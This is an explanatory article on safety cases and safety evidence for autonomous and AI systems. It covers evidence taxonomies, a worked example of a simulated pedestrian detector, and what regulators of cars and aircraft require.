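# Safety evidence for autonomous and AI systems: the kinds of artefact and their weight across industries

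## What counts as safety evidence

Safety evidence is the material that developers use to show that a hazardous system is safe enough to use. For a driverless car, an aircraft control system or a medical device that runs on artificial intelligence (AI), it may include hazard analyses, review records, test results, mathematical proofs, clinical trials and data from everyday operation. Each document, record, dataset or result offered as evidence is called an artefact. In many industries the developer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by the artefacts, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

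*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. The adoption of safety cases accompanied a shift from compliance-based to goal-based regulation. Under the older approach, regulators prescribed steps and checked that companies had taken them. Under the newer one, regulators set the goal, and developers choose how to meet it and defend their choice. The reasoning is that developers know their technology best and that prescriptive rules fall behind it. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless cars that is built around a safety case, according to Connected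 Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, for example that a braking system is acceptably safe on country roads in daylight. No single test could settle a claim that broad, so the author divides it into narrower claims, and divides those again, until each is specific enough for an artefact to count as evidence for or against it. The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. A common argument is that the system is acceptably safe because the developer has dealt with every listed hazard. This holds only if the list is complete, so the case assumes that it is.

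Two notations are commonly used to set this out. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses diagrams. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms hold reasoning steps ("strategies") and circles hold references to evidence ("solutions"), with further symbols for context, justifications and assumptions. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the other notation, which has only the three elements in its name. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument explains how the claim is supported, and an evidence node points to a report. Writers may leave out the argument where the step is obvious.

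Neither notation makes a weak case strong. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not prove it true; the diagram only lets a reader see the basis of a claim and challenge it. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that critics have found little robust evidence that they work as a way of regulating, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger that came to public notice in the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

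### A worked example: a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images unlike the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the image is not rejected, the car brakes at full power. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 artefacts to argue that a machine-learning component is safe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) still includes AMLAS among the recent methods.

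Borg and colleagues began by identifying two hazards, or system states that can lead to harm: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they called ghost braking. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, the risk of a hazard is its severity multiplied by its probability. The team also considered whether the driver could still prevent the harm. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but an attentive driver can counter it by braking, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

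SMIRK's developers also defined its operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. (The UN drafting text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the term almost identically for automated driving.) SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, daylight and clear weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

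One claim in the safety case is that the component's miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres is at most 7%. Artefacts relevant to this claim include a test report, an inspection record and a log of simulated drives.

The test report covers 92,592 simulated images within that range, using human figures that the developers had kept out of the training data. The component missed a pedestrian in 2,927 images, which is 3.2% of the total and about 3.4% of those that contain a pedestrian. This result supports the claim if the images resemble what the camera will capture in use. That assumption is reasonable inside the simulator but would be bold on a real road, since the whole dataset contains eight human figures, including only one child, a boy.

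The inspection record documents a formal review of the data requirements. Engineers from the partner organisations read the specification separately, compared their findings at a meeting and later confirmed the corrections. The record contains no measurement of the detector, so it bears on the 7% claim only indirectly, by giving a reason to think that the test images cover the distances, angles and movements that matter. This assumes that the reviewers knew enough to notice what was missing. A parallel inspection of the system requirements offers some reassurance, since it led the team to add two requirements, one that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size and one that it recognise them whatever their appearance.

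For the log of simulated drives, the team combined starting points, distances, speeds, crossing angles and types of pedestrian into 2,430 possible scenarios, then chose 25 so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25. This supports the claim if the simulated sensors behave like real ones, but the team noted that every pedestrian had the same radar signature and that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results.

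In two of the 25 drives, however, the car hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and SMIRK barely slowed the car before impact. So the log supports the claim that SMIRK detects pedestrians promptly but contradicts the claim that it always prevents a collision. In the test report, the full component missed the pedestrian in 226 (22%) of the 1,031 images where the pedestrian was partly hidden. The report therefore supports the claim that SMIRK stays within a 7% limit on misses for pedestrians in general, but contradicts that claim for partly hidden ones. Borg and colleagues logged this weakness as a known error and concluded that the system met every requirement. The system could meet them all because partly hidden pedestrians make up only about 0.5% of the test images.

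An artefact is evidence only in relation to a claim, and rewording the claim can turn support into refutation. Adding the anomaly detector to the neural network raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, but cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. These results would count in the detector's favour for an assessor concerned with ghost braking, but against it for one concerned with missed pedestrians.

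### Product and process, verification and validation

The test report and the log of drives are product evidence, which concerns the system itself. The inspection record is process evidence, which concerns how the system was made and who made it. The UK Ministry of Defence considers arguments from product evidence generally more credible than appeals to the development process. It also ranks deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, above inductive ones, which extrapolate beyond it, and places arguments that rest on expert judgement or custom last. Yet the Ministry also expects a safety case to include, at minimum, proof that key staff were competent and that the safety management system (the organisation's documented and audited arrangements for managing safety) worked as defined. These positions are compatible because process evidence often matters by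 making product evidence believable. For example, a low miss rate means little if nobody competent chose the test images. Published classifications divide artefacts into more categories than these two.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the system, or the specification, meets the real need. Comparing SMIRK's 3.2% with the 7% limit is verification. Whether 7% is a sensible limit is a validation question, and testing more images can't settle it. Borg and colleagues based the 7% limit on earlier research. They also required that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component miss a pedestrian in at most one image. This second requirement is closer to what matters on the road, because when a camera takes ten images a second, an isolated miss is far less serious than several in a row.

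The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the integrity level, a grade based on the harm a failure could do, which determines how rigorous development must be. In an example from the GSN standard, a primary protection system has level 4 and its backup has level 2. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that a reader could reasonably ask for proof that those levels suit the hazards. In British defence projects, the project team, the contractor and any regulator agree on an integrity requirement, which indicates how rigorous the argument must be.

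### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

The developer produces most of the evidence and so has an interest in the outcome, which is why other people review the case. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, a contractor often writes and maintains the safety case, while a named official in the project owns it and accepts the risk by authorising a summary report. If the project has appointed an independent safety auditor, the auditor examines that report before it is authorised. Some systems also need a regulator's approval, but the project remains responsible. The Ministry wants people to keep trying to refute the case throughout the system's life. If a reason for doubt (a "defeater") undermines a previously accepted argument, the project must question the whole case and may have to withdraw the system from service.

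SMIRK's evaluation was much less independent. Its developers wrote the requirements, took part in the inspections and ran the tests, and three of them decided at a virtual meeting that the system had passed two of its final requirements tests. The main outside check was peer review of the paper. That is acceptable for a research demonstrator that its developers insist should never be installed in a real vehicle, but it would be a serious gap in the safety case for a commercial car.

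The new UN rules for driverless cars leave much to the assessor's judgement. According to a report of the March 2026 session published on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation, the draft rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Researchers have proposed several methods for expressing such judgements as degrees of confidence.

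### Why learned systems are harder to assure

Older safety practice assumes that someone has specified what the system should do, so engineers can trace each requirement to a piece of design or code and test that piece. SMIRK's network learned to recognise people from training images, and nobody wrote the rule it uses. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) argues that traditional assessment methods suit such components badly because these methods rely on design documents or code. The specification may also be missing. Testing and formal verification need explicit criteria, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the safety requirements for these systems as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken human expectations.

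Borg and colleagues addressed part of the problem by specifying the data. For example, their images had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. But a requirement on data constrains behaviour only indirectly. The team found by experiment that the network did not learn to tell pedestrians from simple shapes until they added images of cylinders to the training data. A learned component can also cause harm without malfunctioning, because a network that overlooks a pedestrian may be working exactly as it was built. ISO 26262, the established functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards from malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

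A network can fail when its inputs in operation differ from its training data, and test images from the same source as the training images will not reveal the problem. Developers therefore add monitors that run during operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats monitoring as the way to ensure that design-time assumptions remain valid throughout the system's life. But a monitor trained on data also needs evidence of its own. SMIRK's anomaly detector could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

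Human supervision used to cover some of these weaknesses. The SMIRK team could rate a missed pedestrian as controllable because a driver sat behind the wheel. Habli and colleagues point out that handing such tasks to AI removes a safeguard that much of the older practice relied on. In a driverless car, the same 3.2% miss rate would have to support the much stronger claim that the car is safe without a driver to intervene.

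Updates add a further difficulty because a test report describes only the version tested. Retraining a network to correct one kind of error can change its response to images it previously handled well, and engineers cannot confine the change to one module as they often can with conventional code. The UK Ministry of Defence already expects a review after modifications that affect safety, changes in the operating environment or new information from accidents, so a manufacturer that retrains its detector every month would face a monthly review. A May 2026 status report published on GlobalAutoRegs lists system updates, and the thresholds for them, among the topics before the UN group on automated driving. AMLAS also requires verification images that have not influenced training in any way, and the images gradually lose that independence if a team keeps using them to choose between successive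 versions.

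## How safety evidence has been classified

The division into product and process evidence is too coarse for a developer preparing for certification, the formal judgement by a regulator or licensing body that a system is safe to use. Unless the developer and the certifier agree early about which artefacts they need, the developer may not record details that the certifier later asks for, and reconstructing them is slow and expensive. Safety standards are of limited help because they require adequate evidence but often leave "adequate" deliberately vague so they can apply to many kinds of system. Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), in *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, gave these problems as reasons for compiling a detailed list of what counts as safety evidence.

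### Forty-nine types of evidence

The team screened 4,963 publications from 1990 to 2012 and kept 218 peer-reviewed studies from eight application domains. They counted as evidence any information or artefact that helps to build confidence that a system operates safely and to show that it meets a safety standard. An artefact can do one without the other. For example, a project's communication plan may satisfy a clause in a standard while giving an assessor almost no reason to think the system safe.

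The resulting taxonomy is a tree that ends in 49 basic types. Its first split is between process information and product information. The process side covers plans, records of activities and the resources used, such as software tools. The plans alone include those for configuration management (the control of versions), quality assurance, communication, risk management, verification and validation, modification, and operation. The product side includes:

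- safety analysis results, which describe possible accidents, hazards and their causes, the risks, and the measures against them
- requirements and design specifications
- source code and object code
- results of tests and of model checking, an automated search through every state of a model of the system
- records of how a component has performed in past service.

*Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, an earlier conference paper by Nair and de la Vara based on 171 studies, describes how the team built the tree. The team revised it several times in response to comments from experts in safety and certification, and every evidence type in it appears in at least two studies. The paper also considers a long-running dispute over whether evidence should concern the process or the product. The general conclusion in the literature was that assessors need both.

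Some types of evidence appear far more often than others. In the 2014 review, hazard causes and risk analysis results each appear in 51% of the 218 studies, while system testing results appear in 1%, or two or three studies. Of the studies in the conference paper, 43% mentioned hazard specifications, 34% accident specifications, 21% design specifications and 21% requirements specifications.

Only nine of the 49 types appear in all eight domains. The aviation studies cover 90% of the types, while the single robotics study covers 41%. The spread therefore reflects how much researchers had written about each domain at least as much as what the domains require. A type had to appear in that one robotics study to count as common to all domains, so more robotics studies could have raised the count of nine but not lowered it.

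### Why frequency is not weight

The weight of an artefact is how far it should change an assessor's confidence in a particular claim. These percentages count mentions, so they do not show that hazard analysis, at the top, carries more weight than system testing, at the bottom. SMIRK's developers, for example, had to identify missed pedestrians as a hazard to write a sensible safety case, but listing that hazard did not establish how often the detector would miss a pedestrian.

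How the team divided the tree also affects the counts. For tests, they adopted an existing classification with many small categories, including system tests, tests within the normal range of inputs and "non-operational" tests. They did not divide safety analysis by technique, so studies that used quite different techniques to find the causes of hazards are counted together. Merging the test categories would raise the figure for testing without any change in the evidence.

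The search may have favoured hazard analysis too. The conference paper's database search combined phrases such as "safety analysis", "safety requirements" and "safety certification" with terms such as "evidence" or "safety case", but included no term for testing. A paper on test methods for aircraft software would have been less likely to turn up than one on analysing the software's hazards, even if certifiers relied heavily on the tests.

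Nair and colleagues also found that 72% of the studies had no validation in practice. The conference paper's standard for validation was fairly low, since a trial on a real project, an analysis of data from one, or a survey of practitioners would have been enough. Qualitative methods accounted for 68% of the work on assessing whether evidence is adequate. So the review is a good guide to what researchers have called evidence, but it offers little information about which artefacts have helped anyone reach a correct decision about safety.

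Members of the same team then surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 application domains for *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards* (Nair, De La Vara and colleagues, 2015). These practitioners most often used verification and validation artefacts, requirements specifications and design specifications. This is very different from the order in the literature, where hazard causes and risk analysis came first, probably because engineers produce specifications and test results on every project, whereas a researcher needs to mention them only when a paper is about them.

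The survey also found that researchers and practitioners organise evidence differently. The conference paper included 91 studies that proposed or used a way of structuring evidence, and 85% of them built the structure around an argument, most often in GSN or the claims, arguments and evidence notation. Practitioners used text more than graphical notations. They mostly checked by hand whether the evidence was complete and what a change would affect, and they often assessed it with checklists and expert judgement. Nair and colleagues concluded in their survey that researchers had spent considerable effort on techniques that industry had rarely adopted.

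The survey is the better source for judging day-to-day practice, although it covered 52 people across 11 domains, fewer than five per domain on average. But how often engineers use a type of evidence doesn't show how much weight it carries either. An engineer may submit a design specification on every project because a standard requires one, while the assessor may learn more from a single unexpected test failure.

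### Seven families for AI

The studies in the 2014 review date from before neural networks were common in the products that regulators now assess. Lionel Briand, who co-wrote that review, later helped produce a taxonomy for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases this taxonomy on 112 studies collected by August 2025 and seven influential papers that the team's search had missed. Some of the 112 do not concern AI, but the team kept them because they set out general principles for safety arguments.

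They propose a new scheme mainly because developers discover many of an AI model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Later changes to the model, its instructions or the tools it can use may then invalidate old evidence. They classify claims and arguments as well as evidence, and divide the evidence into seven families. The table gives one example from each family, with the points they consider most important for its quality.

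| Family | Example artefact | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Report of a red-team exercise, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | Whether the tests represent real use, cover its conditions and can be repeated |
| Comparative | Safety benchmark scores for a new system and the one it replaces | Whether the comparison is fair and the difference statistically significant |
| Model-based | Estimate of the chance of harm from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities | The assumptions, the fit with real data and the effect of changing the inputs |
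| Expert-derived | Delphi study, which collects experts' estimates over several rounds | The range of expertise, the reasoning and the stated uncertainty |
| Formal methods | Model-checking result | Whether the proof is sound and the model matches the real system |
| Operational and field data | Drift report, which records changes since release | Whether the records are recent, authentic and tied to the right version |
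| Mechanistic | Attribution map, which shows the parts of an input that influenced the output | No criteria specific to this family |

The families overlap, which Lee and colleagues call "expected and legitimate". For example, SMIRK's test report is empirical evidence because it records how the detector behaved on thousands of images, but it also provides comparative evidence because it compares the detector with and without the anomaly monitor. Lee and colleagues also list proofs about parts of a system under both formal methods and mechanistic evidence. The overlap does no harm when a developer uses the families as a checklist of possible sources, but an assessor who counted families to judge how varied the evidence was could count one report twice.

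Studies use the families very unevenly. In the team's mapping, about 40 studies explicitly present empirical evidence, 17 present operational and field data, 14 use formal methods and only six use mechanistic evidence. A separate column lists studies that seemed to fit a category but did not use its name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that interpretation could bias these assignments.

The reviewers found three recurring weaknesses in the safety cases. Many claim that a system is no worse than another without showing that the other is safe, or without setting a numerical limit. Many cite red-team exercises and audits but omit basic facts about their quality, such as whether the testers were independent, how recent the results are and whether anyone could reproduce them. At most 11 studies (10%) tie their claims to monitoring in use and to what the organisation will do in response, although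 17 present operational data. Some developers therefore seem to collect data from use without stating which result would lead them to withdraw a claim.

To address these weaknesses, the team proposes that every safety case state its comparators and thresholds, its criteria for good evidence, and the events that require a new assessment. They illustrate the approach with one real system, which helps a government evaluate tenders. This example shows that someone can apply the scheme, but not that it improves decisions.

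### Starting from objectives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, starts from what developers need to show and leaves the choice of artefacts largely to them. In its guidance on autonomous systems, SCSC (2022) sets out 44 objectives and expects developers to provide evidence that they have met each one. It arranges the objectives in three levels:

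- The computation level (19 objectives) concerns a component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a route planner, together with its training data, software and hardware.
- The autonomy architecture level (11 objectives) concerns the safeguards around such components, for example checks on the health of sensors.
- The platform level (14 objectives) concerns the complete product, such as a car, and its dealings with people and surroundings.

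SMIRK's evidence would be spread over all three levels. One objective at the computation level is that the data capture the behaviour required of the algorithm. The Club notes that training data contain the requirements only implicitly, so nobody can review those requirements directly. SMIRK's developers ran into this problem when they found that their training data needed images of cylinders. One objective at the architecture level is that the system tolerate inputs unlike its training data, and SMIRK had an anomaly detector for this purpose. At the platform level, safety-related demands on people must be reasonable, so the developers would have to defend their assumption that an attentive driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

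Organising evidence by objective makes gaps easier to notice. A developer working from a list of artefact types can tick off "test report" without realising that nobody has tested how the system responds to unfamiliar images. In a list of objectives, the same gap appears as an objective with no supporting evidence. The drawback is that many of the objectives use words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", so developers have to decide what these mean for their own system and justify their interpretation. The examples of evidence are not requirements.

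SCSC considers every objective relevant to every system, whereas existing standards often let developers of less critical systems skip some requirements. Under SCSC, the effort and the amount of evidence vary with criticality. Where practice is still immature, it advises developers to record techniques they did not use that could plausibly have increased confidence, and to explain why they did not use them. This record would help an independent reviewer, who could otherwise see only the evidence the developer chose to produce.

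The Club acknowledges that the objectives rest more on theory than on practical experience, although several projects had applied an earlier version. It also omits matters that it considers the responsibility of the whole organisation, including staff competence, and its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps that exclusion. The University of York, in its guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, recommends that readers be aware of the 2022 version of the Club's objectives.

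### Evidence for robots at an early stage

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent source on robotics than the single study in the 2014 review. It reports on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, where the researchers asked six UK regulatory and assurance bodies what evidence they would expect in the safety case for an autonomous inspection robot. The six bodies were responsible for workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and civil aviation. Participants discussed robots that look for landslips beside railway lines, photograph rooms containing radioactive material, examine the underwater poles of piers and find fires from the air.

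The bodies' answers included several kinds of evidence that matter most while a design can still change. One was a record that the developers had compared several designs, in line with the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Such a record is hard to produce honestly after the team has committed to a design. The bodies also wanted an explicit statement of what the safety case assumes about the robot and its surroundings, evidence covering fallback modes as well as normal operation, and a guarantee that human operators can intervene. They wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI, so that one fault does not disable both.

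Abeywickrama and colleagues sorted these answers under five themes: components, architectures, interactions, assurance and demonstrators (trial systems). They took the themes from the work packages of their research project and used them to keep the participating bodies anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether the nuclear regulator asked for something that the railway body did not. The themes are also uneven. "Assurance" covers hazard analysis, cybersecurity, data handling, compliance with standards and much of the testing, while "components" contains only the requirement to consider all modes of operation. The report is a useful list of what regulators want to see early, but its themes are a weak basis for classifying evidence.

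### What each scheme reveals and hides

Lee and colleagues group artefacts mainly by what produced them: a test, a proof, a panel of experts or everyday operation. The 2014 review and the Club's objectives group them mainly by whether they concern the development process, the product or one level of the system. None of the four schemes groups artefacts mainly by how directly they bear on the claim, although that is closest to what an assessor needs to know.

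The table below classifies five artefacts under each of these schemes, for a car with a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's. The hazard analysis and the test report resemble real SMIRK artefacts, and the other three are hypothetical. The last column concerns the claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Some placements required judgement because the schemes do not list these exact artefacts.

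| Artefact | Nair and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | SCSC | Abeywickrama and colleagues | Bearing on the 7% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of missed pedestrians and ghost braking | Product: safety analysis | Expert-derived, or model-based if it calculates probabilities | Platform | Assurance | Indirect: explains why misses matter |
| Record of the test team's competence | Process | No clear family | Excluded | Assurance, under quality management | Indirect: a reason to trust the tests |
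| Test report on simulated images | Product: testing | Empirical | Computation | Demonstrators | Direct, if the images resemble real use |
| Proof that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian | Product: model checking | Formal methods | Platform | Assurance | None |
| Log of missed pedestrians from cars in use | Product: service history | Operational and field data | Platform | Demonstrators | Direct, if another sensor reveals the misses |

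The split between process and product separates the competence record from the other four artefacts, which it groups together. This helps a certifier check that the developer has offered more than paperwork. It is less helpful for comparing a proof with a test report, which can mislead in different ways. A test report may leave out the conditions that cause failures. A proof covers every case within its model, but the model may not match the car that the factory builds.

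Lee and colleagues' families make those differences clear, but they have no obvious place for the competence record. The nearest is the operational family, which includes audit trails and approval records. A developer who used the seven families as a complete checklist could forget to ask whether the people who chose the test images were competent. The Club's objectives also leave out competence, but this is deliberate, because the Club expects the organisation's safety management system to deal with it.

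The Club's levels are the most useful for spotting a claim that goes beyond its evidence. The test report belongs to the computation level, and a low miss rate for the detector does not establish that the car will stop in time, as the two collisions in SMIRK's simulated drives showed. But the levels do not separate methods. The proof, the hazard analysis and the log all belong to the platform level, although an assessor would need different skills to check each.

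Only the last column depends on the claim. If the claim were that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the proof would become direct evidence and the test report on images would be irrelevant. A developer can therefore classify an artefact by type once, but must judge how direct the evidence is for each new claim.

The UK Ministry of Defence prefers deductive arguments, but a deductive argument can still rest on a doubtful premise. Lee and colleagues class an appeal to compliance as deductive: this system follows our safety framework, no system that follows it poses an unacceptable risk, and so this system poses none. The conclusion follows, but all the doubt is in the second premise, and a compliance certificate supports only the first.

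Even direct evidence can carry little weight if its quality is poor. Another thousand images of SMIRK's eight human figures would do less to support a claim about real roads than a small, well-chosen set of photographs of people who were not in the detector's training data.

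## What regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices ask for

Regulators largely decide which artefacts a developer must produce. They may read a document in full before the product goes on sale, sample it during an audit, or ask for it only after an accident.

### Road vehicles under the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two texts with a shared technical basis, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They fall under different treaties, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. No. 26 is a template for national law under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Each signatory should start the process of incorporating the template or explain in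 writing why it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

No. 185, voted on in June, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that the regulation would take effect in roughly a month.

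No. 185 covers systems that can do all of the driving within their operational design domain, including those that let the driver look away but may still need the driver's help. It would not cover SMIRK, because an emergency brake only assists a driver.

Manufacturers must have a safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global text, mentions periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The auditors examine how the company identifies and controls risks, so their findings are process evidence.

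The safety case must show that the driving system itself poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The performance requirements are qualitative. Sidley quotes one of them, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Neither text sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so a manufacturer would have to choose a figure like SMIRK's 7% and defend it.

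The manufacturer must also decide what "competent and careful" means in practice. For example, it could compare its system with a mathematical model of an alert driver or with human crash statistics. Proposed guidance published on GlobalAutoRegs does not rank any approach above the others and lets manufacturers combine several. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with evidence that an assessor cannot easily compare.

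Test evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can repeat dangerous situations thousands of times, test tracks add real sensors and brakes, and public roads add people who behave unpredictably. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is enough.

The rules also require the manufacturer to show coverage, the share of operating situations it has tested. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes these requirements, though the company sells software for measuring coverage and so has an interest in stressing them. The manufacturer must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge whether coverage was reasonable. Assessors then consider the three kinds of testing together, so road tests can fill a gap left by simulation.

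SMIRK's 25 simulated drives include every pair of conditions, which is a metric with a target. Under No. 185, the developers would also have to explain why pairs were enough, and test conditions at and beyond the edge of the domain, such as dusk. Foretellix adds that the regulation does not accept miles driven as evidence, but cites no paragraph for this. The requirement for road testing suggests a narrower reading, that mileage is not enough by itself.

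A manufacturer that relies on a simulator must show that the simulator's results are credible, for instance by repeating simulated manoeuvres on a track. Under the draft global text, authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

The remaining artefacts concern the period after approval. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* divides the reportable events into critical and significant occurrences. Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder. According to Sidley, the recorder must resist tampering and deliver data in standard formats, and the manufacturer must provide enough information for others to interpret the data. Before approval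 there may be no field data, so the authority can check only the monitoring process and the recorder.

### What can stop an approval under No. 185

Under No. 185, a national type-approval authority reviews the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. The rules require both an audited management system and a convincing safety case, so a serious failure in either should stop the approval. Poor test coverage can also stop it, because the authority can consider a safety case robust only if its test evidence "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", in the wording Foretellix quotes.

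An approval in one country also gives access to the market in others, so those countries rely on the competence of the authority that grants it. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Britain answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. A receiving country could repeat the measurement in a fixed braking test, but with a safety case it has to trust the granting authority's judgement.

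Guidance on that judgement is unfinished. The earliest date for its adoption is March 2027, after No. 185 is due to take effect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A British paper among the October 2026 documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies requirements in No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, as well as instructions that match no requirement. Another, from Japan, raises the question of how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such systems give assessors few intermediate results to check.

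Some places have their own rules. The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. In the UK, Gardner expects the UN rules to inform technical approval, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate authorisation and licensing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Chinese representative had told the UN working party that January that the national rules would build on the draft global text but add more detailed provisions.

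### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority has to approve a car before sale. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule in force as of May 2026 dealt specifically with automated driving. A company could therefore sell a car that met the existing standards for brakes, lights and crash protection without showing the federal government a safety case for the software that drives it.

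The UN approach is hard to fit into this system. Sidley points out that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas the test in the UN text is whether a risk is unreasonable. The firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, but that the text may influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

The US agency is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and possible chapters of the guidance include safety cases, safety management systems and testing methods. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and extend the agency's powers over these vehicles.

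Federal control therefore comes mostly after sale. The agency can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Some states add a check before deployment; California, for example, requires a permit. Under US federal rules, an artefact that could block an approval in Europe may matter only once an investigator or a court asks for it.

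### Aircraft: from failure effects to software levels

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The safety evidence begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and rates the effects. Engineers then assess whether the proposed design keeps each failure rare enough, and later check the finished system against the same targets. Two industry documents, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, describe this development process and the methods of analysis.

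A catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable". Under FAA and EASA guidance, this means about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. No single fault may be able to cause such a failure. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no programme of test flights could demonstrate this rate. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the way the design combines them.

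Software does not wear out, so this calculation doesn't work for it. A programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore assigns a program an integrity level based on the worst effect its failure could have, rather than a failure rate. The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. The FAA and EASA accept it as one way to comply with their rules.

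| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

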